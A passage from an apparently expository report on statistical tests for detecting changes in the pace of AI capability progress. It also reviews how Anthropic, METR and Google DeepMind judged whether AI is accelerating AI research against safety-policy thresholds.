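The tests described so far search a finished record. Catching a speed-up as it happens requires deciding after every release whether to raise an alarm. An ordinary test's stated false-alarm rate applies only when the test is run once on a fixed set of data, so it does not hold if the test is rerun after each release.

Suppose the trend never changes, and after each release an analyst tests at the 5% level whether the forecast errors since monitoring began average zero. The chance of at least one false alarm is 5% after the first release, 14% after five, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty. It keeps growing for as long as the testing continues, but because the tests share most of their data, it grows more slowly than with independent tests, where it would reach 64% after twenty releases. *Multivariate methods for monitoring structural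 change*, published by the Bank of England, gives the same warning about testing economic series every period.

Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996) point out in *Monitoring Structural Change* that an ordinary test repeated on every new observation will eventually report a break even if none exists. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which implies that a running sum of pure noise eventually exceeds any fixed number of standard deviations.

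Monitoring therefore needs another measure of false alarms, usually the average run length, which is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. The earlier rule, for example, raises an alarm whenever a release scores more than two standard deviations above the old line. Each release on a steady trend has a 2.3% chance of doing so, so the average run length is 1/0.023, or about 44 releases.

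### Page's CUSUM

That rule ignores a run of scores that are all slightly high. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds such scores together. To look for faster progress, an analyst does the following:

1. Forecast the new model's score from the old trend.
2. Subtract the forecast from the actual score and divide by the standard deviation of the noise. Call the result z.
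3. Replace the running total S with max(0, S + z − k). S starts at zero.
4. Raise an alarm if S exceeds h.

The allowance k makes S drift downward while the trend holds, and resetting negative totals to zero stops old low scores from hiding a new rise. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the standard advice to set k at half the shift one wants to detect, so k is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. With k set this way, the chart has the shortest average delay of any chart with the same average run length.

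In the invented record below, k is 0.5, h is 4, and scores rise by one standard deviation from release 5 onward.

| Release | z | S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 11 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 4.7 (alarm) |

The chart raises an alarm at the eighth release after the change, even though no single error reaches two standard deviations. S was last at zero after release 3, which suggests that the change began at release 4, one release earlier than it actually did.

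The statistics company SAS publishes average run lengths for such charts. The table converts three of them to years, assuming eight frontier releases a year. That rate is close to the recent pace on the ECI, where 13 models set records in the 21 months from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5.

| h | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
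| 3 | 118 releases (15 years) | 6.4 releases (0.8 years) |
| 4 | 335 releases (42 years) | 8.4 releases (1.05 years) |
| 5 | 931 releases (116 years) | 10.4 releases (1.3 years) |

A rule that tests each release separately would need a threshold of 2.75 standard deviations to match the average of 335 releases between false alarms. It would then take an average of 25 releases to detect the same shift.

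Run lengths vary widely, so a false alarm can come well before the 42-year average. The chance of one in the first five years is about 10%. A second chart with the signs reversed can detect slowdowns, but running both halves the average run length to 168 releases, or 21 years.

The detection times in the table are for a level shift. After a slope change, the errors from the old line keep growing. If the pace doubles from 8 to 16 points a year and the noise is 2 points, each release lies half a standard deviation further above the old line than the one before. If the models fell exactly on the new line, S would pass 4 at the fifth release, after seven and a half months.

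### What a short baseline does to the guarantee

All these figures hold only if the analyst knows the old trend and the noise exactly. In practice, the analyst estimates both from a baseline, the scores recorded before monitoring starts. If the estimated mean is too low by a quarter of a standard deviation, every later score looks too high, and the average run length is 77 releases instead of 335, according to SAS's table. With twelve baseline scores, the standard error of the mean is 0.29 standard deviations, so an error of that size would not be unusual.

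A trend line is harder still, because monitoring requires extrapolating it. For a line fitted to twelve evenly spaced releases, the standard error of the forecast line is 0.6 standard deviations at the next release and 1.2 at the eighth, which is more than the shift the chart is meant to detect. The fitted slope will be too low by at least one standard error about one time in six. If it is too low by exactly one standard error, models still on the old trend would trigger the alarm at the tenth release, after 15 months, even with no noise in the new scores.

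Misjudging the noise can also make false alarms more frequent. If the true standard deviation is 25% larger than the estimate, the average run length falls from 335 to about 90. If half of each deviation carries over to the next release, the average run length falls to a few dozen.

In *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, Gandy and Kvaløy (2011) simulated the simpler case of a chart with an estimated mean. They set the threshold so that a chart with a known mean would have an average run length of 100. Even when the mean was estimated from 1,000 observations, the actual average run length varied substantially between baselines. *Controlling the EWMA S² control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) and *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) study other control charts and recommend at least 100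 baseline samples of several measurements each. At eight releases a year, even 100 single scores would take more than twelve years to collect.

Gandy and Kvaløy correct for this by raising the threshold. They resample the baseline many times, re-estimate the chart from each resample, and calculate how much higher the threshold must be for about 90% of baselines to give the intended run length. In their examples, this slows detection only modestly. With a baseline of a dozen scores around a sloping line, the increase would have to be much larger.

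A self-starting chart instead updates its estimates after every observation. *CUSUM ARL* (2019) argues that this solves the estimation problem completely, provided that the user gathers new warm-up data after each alarm. However, releases after a change also enter the estimates, so the forecast starts to follow the new trend. In the example of a doubled pace, refitting the line after each release delays the alarm from the fifth release to the eighth, assuming a baseline of twelve releases and new models that lie exactly on the new line.

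The baseline must also be free of breaks, which *Sequential monitoring for distributional changepoints using degenerate U-statistics* (2025) calls the noncontamination assumption. A baseline that runs through 2024 probably violates it, since the pace appears to have changed that year. Starting the baseline after the first reasoning models avoids the problem but leaves only the 13 records just mentioned.

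### A limit on the total risk

A CUSUM chart rarely raises a false alarm, but it is certain to raise one eventually. Chu and colleagues wanted a test that could run forever with, say, a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Their CUSUM monitoring test uses recursive residuals, which *Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change* (Otto and Breitung, 2020) defines as standardised one-step forecast errors. Before each release, the analyst refits the trend and forecasts the next score, then divides the forecast error by a factor that allows for uncertainty in the fitted line. If there is no break and the noise is independent and normal, these residuals are independent too, even for a sloping trend.

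The test adds up the residuals since the end of the baseline and raises an alarm when

|sum of residuals| / (σ√T) > √(r·[ln r + ln(1/α²)])

T is the number of baseline releases, r is the total number of releases so far divided by T, σ is the estimated noise, and α is the permitted total risk of a false alarm. The boundary on the right rises just fast enough that a steady series has a total chance α of ever crossing it.

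For T = 12 and α = 5%, the residuals must average more than 2.5 standard deviations to trigger an alarm after four monitored releases. This threshold falls to 1.4 after eight releases and 0.7 after 24. In the example where the pace doubles as soon as monitoring starts, models on the new line would cross the boundary at the eleventh release, about 16 months after the change. The self-starting CUSUM took eight releases, so the lifetime guarantee delays detection by about four and a half months in this example.

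A break that comes later in the monitoring period takes longer to detect, because the residuals from before it add only noise to the sum while the boundary keeps rising. Otto and Breitung therefore add residuals backward from the newest one, checking every possible starting point, so that the informative residuals come first. They found much shorter delays than with the original test.

Setting an end date for monitoring also saves statistical power. Kojadinovic and Verdier (2020), in *Nonparametric sequential change-point detection for multivariate time series*, fix the number of new observations in advance and use simulation or resampling to choose thresholds that spread the risk of a false alarm roughly evenly across them. For 24 releases, or three years, a total risk of 5% allows about 0.2% at each release.

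All these guarantees are approximate. They become more accurate as the baseline grows, but twelve releases are far too few to rely on them. *Sequential monitoring for explosive volatility regimes* (2024), which applies the same approach to financial data, used baselines of 500 to 5,000 observations and still found more false alarms than intended, so it recommends a higher boundary for finite samples.

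### Bayesian online detection

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) replaces the alarm with a probability for each possible run length, the number of observations since the last change, and updates these probabilities after each observation. At each step, the current run either grows by one or ends. The hazard rate H is the prior probability that it ends. If changes come once every λ observations on average and are equally likely after a run of any length, H is 1/λ.

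After a new score arrives, the algorithm does the following for every possible run length r:

1. Work out how probable the new score is, given only the scores in that run.
2. Multiply by the previous probability of r and by 1 − H. The result is the weight for a run of r + 1.
3. Multiply the same two probabilities by H instead, and add up the results over all r. The total is the weight for a run of zero, meaning that the next score starts a new run.
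4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they become probabilities.

The probability of a run length of zero always equals H, because no score from the new run has arrived yet. The first evidence of whether a break occurred comes one release later, when a new run and the old one predict different scores.

Suppose forecast errors on the old trend have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the mean error in a new run has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The analyst is sure that the old trend has held until now and expects a change every 20 releases, so H is 5%. If the next release has an error of 2.5, the probability that the trend has changed rises from 5% to 22%. A second error of 2.5 raises it to 83%. If the analyst instead expects a change every 250 releases (λ = 250), the same two errors raise the probability only to 2% and then 27%.

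Adams and MacKay set λ to 250 for both 4,050 measurements from a borehole and three years of daily share returns. With eight AI releases a year, that value would mean one change every 31 years. An analyst can't tell which value of λ is right from only a dozen or two releases, and so should report the result for several.

The original method also assumes that scores within a run are independent draws from one distribution, which is not true of a rising trend. An analyst can instead fit a regression line within each run, but the method then treats the new line as unrelated to the old one. It therefore needs at least two scores to suggest a new slope, and more to estimate it well. If the slope changes without a jump in scores, a version that keeps the lines joined would need fewer scores to estimate the new slope.

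The output is the probability that the pace has changed, which is what people usually want to know, but it comes with no limit on false alarms. If a high probability will trigger some action, the analyst still has to simulate steady trends and count how often the probability gets that high.

### E-detectors

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, start from betting. Before each release, a gambler adds one unit of money to the pot and bets all of it that the score will be higher than the old trend predicts. The bet multiplies the pot by a number L, which must average at most 1 if the old trend still holds, whatever has happened so far. The pot M therefore follows

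M = L·(previous M + 1)

After n releases the gambler has put in n units. Because the bets are fair or worse, the expected pot is at most n, even if the gambler uses a rule to decide when to stop. If the rule is to stop and raise an alarm when M reaches A, the pot is then worth at least A, so the average number of releases before a false alarm must be at least A. This argument does not require a long baseline.

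For the invented record in the CUSUM table, a suitable bet on a one-standard-deviation rise is L = e^(z − 0.5). The pot grows from 153 after release 11 to 462 after release 12. This takes it past the alarm threshold of A = 335, so the alarm comes at release 12, as it did with CUSUM.

In other cases, a more general guarantee requires a higher threshold. Page's chart achieves a run length of 335 with a threshold of 4 because the full distribution of the errors is known. For the same run length, the general guarantee for a CUSUM-style e-detector would require a threshold of ln 335, or 5.8, and S had reached only 4.7 when the record ended. Shin and colleagues recommend the version shown above, which adds up the bets, because it always raises the alarm at least as soon as the CUSUM-style version at the same threshold.

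The bets do not require the noise to be normal or constant in size. Shin and colleagues looked for an improvement in the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, using only the points margin in each game. They assumed that no margin would exceed 80 points, defined the old state as an average margin of −1 or worse, and set the average run length to at least 1,000 games. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team. A team plays about as many games in one regular season as there would be frontier AI releases in ten years.

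For AI, the old state could be a limit such as "at most 16 points a year", chosen from the upper end of the estimated range. The analyst then doesn't have to treat an uncertain slope as exact, although a high limit makes a mild speed-up harder to detect. The scores don't have to be independent, but the bet must be fair given past scores, so the forecast or the limit has to allow for persistent deviations.

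E-detectors can also limit the risk of a false alarm over a stated period. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves that, for its detector, this risk is at most m/A within m observations. Setting A = 800 would therefore keep it to at most 5% over 40 releases, or five years. Shin and colleagues describe a version that limits the risk over all time, as the test of Chu and colleagues does, but this version takes longer to detect a break the longer the old trend has lasted.

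### Which method suits sparse releases?

| Method | Limit on false alarms | Main assumptions | Choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUSUM | Average run length | Known trend and noise, independent errors | k and h |
| Chu–Stinchcombe–White | Total risk, if the baseline is long | Steady baseline, uncorrelated errors | Baseline and α |
| Bayesian online detection | None without simulation | A full model of scores within each run | λ, priors and alarm level |
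| E-detector | Average run length, at any sample size | An upper limit on the old pace that holds given past scores | Limit, bets and A |

For a dozen or two releases, an e-detector has the most dependable guarantee, as long as its limit on the old pace is realistic. A CUSUM chart is simpler and can be faster, but the analyst should set the threshold h by simulating the whole procedure, including estimating the baseline. The Bayesian method is useful for reporting how evidence accumulates. The Chu–Stinchcombe–White test is the hardest to justify on a baseline this short.

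A limited search found no study that applies any of the four to AI capability scores. Epoch AI compared curves on past data. Ho and colleagues built their detector for monitoring, and it found simulated doublings within two to three months, but they did not set its threshold to control false alarms over repeated use. Anthropic's walk-forward check is closer to monitoring because it compares new models with forecasts based on earlier ones.

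If progress stalls, none of the four methods can detect the slowdown in a frontier series when the analyst updates the chart only at new records, because no model sets a record and the chart receives no data. The analyst can solve this by including every flagship model, whether or not it sets a record. Recomputing the chart after Epoch revises old scores can also add or remove alarms retroactively, so the analyst should keep a log of the original alarms.

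### Can a change be seen coming?

Some ecologists and climate scientists look for signs of an approaching critical transition, in which a stable state disappears and the system moves abruptly to another, as when a clear lake turns murky. Before many such transitions, the system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, which means the autocorrelation φ of its deviations approaches 1. The variance of the deviations also rises, because it equals the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − φ². When φ goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples. The usual early-warning signal is a steady rise in both autocorrelation and variance.

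The signal can also appear by chance. In 2012 the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated stable systems that random shocks occasionally pushed into another state. When they selected only the records that ended in a jump, variance and autocorrelation often seemed to rise beforehand, although the systems had not been losing stability. Studies that test the signals only on famous collapses select their records in a similar way. Someone who searched the AI record for warnings before 2024 because the pace changed that year would be doing the same.

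It is doubtful whether the theory applies to AI progress, because a trend could speed up without any loss of stability, for example after a new training method. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), however, describes a model in which stability matters. In this model, better AI makes research more productive after a delay, while further progress becomes harder, and the balance between these effects determines whether the feedback is stable. If real progress worked this way and approached the threshold of instability slowly, deviations from the trend might start to last longer.

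Detecting that would take far more data than AI releases provide. To distinguish a φ of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with 80% power, an analyst needs about 250 observations in each of two periods, or 31 years of releases per period. An unmodelled bend in the trend also raises both indicators, so an apparent warning may reflect a change that has already happened.

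## What happened when AI developers used break tests in safety assessments?

Anthropic first used a break test in a safety assessment in April 2026, and its estimates of the ratio of the new slope to the old one ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. The company attributed the increase in slope to its human researchers. After its next large model, it concluded that progress had jumped once without accelerating further. By November, newer models had moved further above the old trend, and METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. The dispute had shifted to how much of the speed-up came from AI, and most of the evidence on that question is secret.

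### A threshold of doubled progress

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the company's precautions to what its models can do. One threshold concerns a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the company's tests of that model, gives two ways to meet the threshold. A model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it could dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling the pace. The doubling has to come from automating research, not from hiring more people or buying more chips.

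Anthropic uses the overall pace of capability progress as a first check. If capabilities are not accelerating, it reasons, AI cannot be accelerating them, and if they are, someone has to find out why. The first half of that argument requires a test with enough statistical power to detect an acceleration. In the earlier quarterly example, a 5% test on four releases missed a real doubling 39% of the time, so finding no acceleration in the first year after a change is only weak evidence that none occurred.

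Anthropic changed the wording of its threshold in July 2026. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic now considers the threshold met when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and when automation is a plausible cause. Because expected progress counts, the company can act before a slope is visible. The new wording requires less proof of cause than the April wording did, but using the fastest sustained rate as the baseline makes the threshold harder to meet if the earlier pace varied.

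### The AECI slope test

Anthropic needed a new measure because its old one had stopped working. The company had relied on a set of automated research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could not be speeding up research much. But Mythos Preview passed the thresholds for top human performance. On one task, optimising low-level code for a graphics chip, it achieved a 399-fold speed-up. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of expert work.

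The replacement is a slope test on the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. The April version of the AECI used about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Only a few models and benchmarks link the public and internal data, so AECI scores are not comparable with public ones.

The slope test works like this:

1. Score every setting of each Claude model, such as different levels of reasoning effort, and keep the highest.
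2. Drop every model that did not beat all earlier Claude models.
3. Choose a breakpoint, fit one line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divide the late slope by the early one.
4. Repeat with the breakpoint at each of the three models before the newest.

Keeping the best of several settings adds an upward bias, just as keeping the best of several models does. If newer models come with more settings, the bias grows over time and steepens the trend. Placing all three breakpoints close to the end of the data also goes against the usual practice of trimming, which excludes breakpoints near the ends, although this is hard to avoid when assessing the newest model.

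To check the result, Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and groups of models and recalculated the ratio. It also ran a walk-forward analysis, refitting the whole index at each past release date with only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break at release. This was a sensible check because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure the newest model's score precisely.

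However, a walk-forward check on so few models can't show much. Mythos Preview was the ninth model in the frontier series. If the trend never changed and each model were equally likely to have the largest forecast error, the newest model would have it one time in nine. The real chance is higher because the first few models have too little history to forecast from, which leaves fewer than nine to compare.

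Anthropic also writes that removing benchmarks and models confirmed the "relative stability" of the slope ratio, but concludes that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with the data and method. The second statement fits the published range better. Anthropic considered benchmark selection its greatest uncertainty, because a different reasonable choice could give more or less weight to the strengths of Mythos Preview.

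The error bars on Anthropic's chart are probably too short as well. They show the spread across 100 refits, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks. These samples share most of their data, so their results vary too little, as with METR's frontier points earlier. If the benchmarks are a random sample of those Anthropic could have used, correct intervals would be about twice as wide.

### How a jump becomes a steep slope

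Anthropic found that the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 AECI points a year, a ratio of 1.86, when it placed the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. When it placed the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the pace rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. Only the later breakpoint would have triggered an alarm set at a ratio of 2.

The larger ratio depends on how little time separates two models. On the chart, Mythos Preview is about 8 points above Opus 4.6, and Anthropic announced it 61 days later, which gives a slope of 48 points a year. If the same model had come out after 121 days, the slope would have been 24. Anthropic's figure is 67, and dating Mythos Preview 18 days earlier would account for the difference between 48 and 67. Anthropic employees had been using an early version since 24 February, 19 days after Opus 4.6 came out, and using that date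 would give a slope of 154.

A lasting change of pace is not needed to get such figures. Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, and the system card for that model measured both against the line through Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. Suppose progress jumped by J points once and otherwise continued at the old pace of b points a year. The slope between a model before the jump and one released d years later, after the jump, is b + J/d, so

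slope ratio = 1 + J/(b·d)

With a jump of 5.8 points and a pace of 13.6, the ratio depends only on how long the late segment is.

| Length of late segment | Slope ratio from a jump alone |
| --- | --- |
| 19 days | 9.2 |
| 61 days | 3.6 |
| 121 days | 2.3 |
| 6 months | 1.9 |
| 1 year | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 1.2 |

If the late segment is shorter than about five months, this jump looks like a doubling. The jump also explains the milder result. If Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 lie exactly on the old line and Mythos Preview lies 5.8 points above it, the best-fit line through the three rises by 28.9 points a year, almost exactly what Anthropic reported.

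Noise could also have produced some of those 5.8 points. If the eight earlier models' scores typically scatter around their trend line by 1 point, the next model would land this far from the line about 0.3% of the time even if the trend had not changed. If they scatter by 2 points, that rises to about 6%, not counting the extra uncertainty in the newest score.

### Anthropic's four reasons

In the April assessment, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was below the threshold mainly because, in employees' daily use, it did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The break test was not the deciding evidence. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic said it was less confident that this model was below the threshold than it had been for any earlier model, and gave four reasons for not attributing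 the bend to AI.

Anthropic identified the research advances behind the gains, and the people involved said AI had not helped them significantly. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details are commercially sensitive. METR later lent some support to this account when it judged that factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up of late 2025.

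Anthropic also pointed out that the test is backward-looking. Any AI help in building Mythos Preview would have come from older models, and the effect of Mythos Preview itself would appear only in its successors. This is correct, but it also means that the slope test can never rule out that the model under assessment will accelerate AI progress.

The most disputed reason concerns productivity. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Doubling the pace would take roughly a 40-fold productivity gain.

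Cotra's simple model gives a much lower figure. It has two steps:

1. Better algorithms are only part of progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs. To double overall progress through algorithms alone, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast.
2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments in equal measure, so the gain from faster labour is its square root. Researchers must therefore work about 6 to 9 times as fast.

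Cotra widens this to a range of 4 to 9. Since the easiest ideas run out sooner when research speeds up, Cotra puts the uplift needed by late 2026 at around 10. In October, some staff gave answers as high as 12 in informal polls. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' output, Anthropic's April figures imply that a 12-fold uplift speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.6, which is below the threshold. Cotra's two steps give 2.2 to 2.6 for the same uplift, which is above it.

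The surveys are weak evidence. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR gave the October polls little weight because staff answered without much thought. In May 2026 METR (2026) had already criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its case. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before AI could do all of the research.

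Code output provides a way to estimate uplift without relying on opinion. In July, METR (2026) used the eightfold increase in the amount of code Anthropic's researchers were producing. If they used to spend half their time coding, and the new code is as good and as concise as the old, a standard economic model implies an overall uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. Under Cotra's model, that uplift would make the pace only 34% to 45% faster. METR counted only help with coding, so the true uplift could be higher.

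Anthropic's last reason was that early claims of major discoveries by Mythos Preview had proved overstated on closer inspection. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had written. Anthropic acknowledged a selection bias, because it had followed up claims that the model had achieved a lot but had not looked for contributions that nobody had noticed.

### Could later models separate a jump from a faster pace?

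Opus 4.7 was 1 point above the old trend line, within the error bars. This seems to favour a jump confined to the larger Mythos models. But it provides almost no evidence about whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research, because Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally for only seven weeks when Opus 4.7 came out. The slope test excludes Opus 4.7 because it did not set a record.

Claude Mythos 5 scored 161.3, about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic read this as a jump without further acceleration.

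If there had been only a jump, the gap above the old line would stay at 5.8 points. If the pace had doubled from Mythos Preview onward, the gap would grow by about 1.1 points a month, reaching 9.2 after three months, 12.6 after six and 19.4 after a year. Suppose the chart shows an interval of 2 points either way for each model. Doubling that interval, for the reason given above, makes it 4 points either way. The difference between two models is then uncertain by 4 to 5.7 points, depending on how much of their error they share. Distinguishing a jump from a doubling would therefore require a model released three and a half to five months after Mythos Preview.

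Mythos 5 came too early to show whether the pace of progress had doubled. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers the model and describes the company as of 15 July, 14 weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's reading was reasonable, but a doubled pace would have changed the score by at most 3.7 points by then.

Two later results were evidence against the break being only a jump. Claude Opus 5, at 162.1, was the first Opus model clearly above the old trend, so the gains had spread beyond the Mythos line. Those gains may not have come from faster research, because a developer can train a smaller model on the output of a larger one. The August report also describes an unreleased system that Anthropic calls Model 2. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models substitute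 for Anthropic's researchers. Progress on this test had stalled at Mythos 5 and then resumed with Model 2.

### METR's assessment in October

The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's estimates, which compare progress since October 2025 with the earlier pace.

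| Estimate | Ratio of new pace to old |
| --- | --- |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

A ratio of 1.9 does not by itself rule out a jump. Mythos Preview appeared about halfway through METR's year. If scores had risen at the old pace of 13.6 points a year before and after a jump of 5.8 points, a line fitted to the year's evenly spaced releases would rise by 22 points. That is a ratio of 1.6, which is inside METR's interval. The case against a jump depends on the most recent scores, several of which come from models Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looks only at public models can argue for a single step at Mythos Preview, but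 he considers the argument untenable once the internal models are included.

dprkay, who expected a large jump, agrees that METR refuted a jump with no change of pace. But two of the internal models share their dates with public ones and score within 1.7 points of them, and dprkay suspects that they are versions of the same underlying model. If so, they add less evidence than two separate models would. dprkay also finds that the recent Opus models improved by about 35 points a year, while the Mythos line rose by 27 to 29. The two lines would soon cross, so at least one of those slopes is temporary. A smaller model catching up with a larger one would produce a temporary slope like that.

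### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who took no part in METR's assessment, argued that its findings showed the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

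These positions are closer than they sound, because the estimated ratio is almost at the threshold of 2. Treating METR's interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true ratio exceeds 2. The baseline also matters, because METR used the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic progressed faster than that average for some sustained part of the period, the July wording would require a higher pace now.

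Whether a threshold is met can also depend on how it treats causes. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level. On a natural reading, the April policy requires AI alone to double the pace, which at the same 80% share happens only when overall progress is 2.25 times as fast as before. The July version is naturally read as requiring a doubled pace with AI as a plausible cause, so it is met at a ratio of 2.

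### Can anyone check the cause?

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding what could help competitors. METR kept the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the subjects the redactions covered, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow further acceleration.

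Outsiders can therefore see that an independent team examined the evidence, but not how the team got from that evidence to the 80% figure. METR lacked decisive evidence about AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. dprkay points out that one researcher's favoured explanation appears in the report only as a redacted factor other than AI. Bot Mutiny notes that METR took no payment from Anthropic. It also notes that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company, and that METR recognises it could lose future access if it criticises redactions.

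Of the alternatives, METR rejects growth in computing power most firmly. Todd had suspected in spring that Mythos Preview owed its scores to an increase in computing power that Anthropic could not sustain. In December, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that set records, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. That makes Todd's suspicion less likely, although Mythos Preview could be an exception. dprkay still finds it hard to see why Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7 unless Anthropic used unusually little computing power on Opus 4.7.

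A more serious rival explanation appears in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Using public ECI scores, nostalgebraist finds that the 2024 speed-up happened at OpenAI, which then led the field for a while. Anthropic's models show no bend that year, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025. Because each company sped up once, by about the same factor, nostalgebraist suggests that both bends may reflect the same change, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic a year later.

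This would explain why METR's ratio falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, since OpenAI's faster pace would then already be in the baseline. METR offers two other explanations for the gap: Anthropic's early scores may be too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The timing fits poorly with nostalgebraist's explanation. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before METR's break date, so the explanation requires that reinforcement learning reached a large scale there much later than it first appeared. METR also saw internal data on reinforcement learning and still judged that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration. Readers without access to those data cannot tell how strongly the data count against nostalgebraist's explanation. Future scores could help distinguish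 the two explanations, because a delayed one-off change should leave Anthropic at a constant new pace, whereas a feedback loop should keep steepening the trend.

Combining data from several companies can also create a bend that is absent from each company's own trend. Todd's example is revenue, which has grown three- to fourfold a year at OpenAI and about tenfold at Anthropic. Their combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share increases, even if neither company speeds up. The growth rate of a frontier series also rises when the lead passes from a slower developer to a faster one.

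In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish more direct evidence of how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to give outside evaluators the same access as its internal risk teams. During METR's visit, Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it splits computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR reached a conclusion on it.

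### Google DeepMind's account

Google DeepMind examined the same question in October and reached the opposite conclusion about itself. The first finding in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and the second is that AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

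Much as with Anthropic in April, a new model beat the trend and the developer named causes other than AI. Google's claim of a steady rate is reasonable, since one high score cannot show whether the pace has changed, but confirming it would take a year of further models. If Google published its spending on computing power and the scores in its index, outsiders could check its explanation more easily than Anthropic's. The company's view may also be shifting. In an interview that The News International reported in November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

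### Pretraining loss as another measure

In late November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures for pretraining loss, a measure that doesn't rely on benchmarks. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At those rates, it fell more in the nine months after February 2026 than in the three years before.

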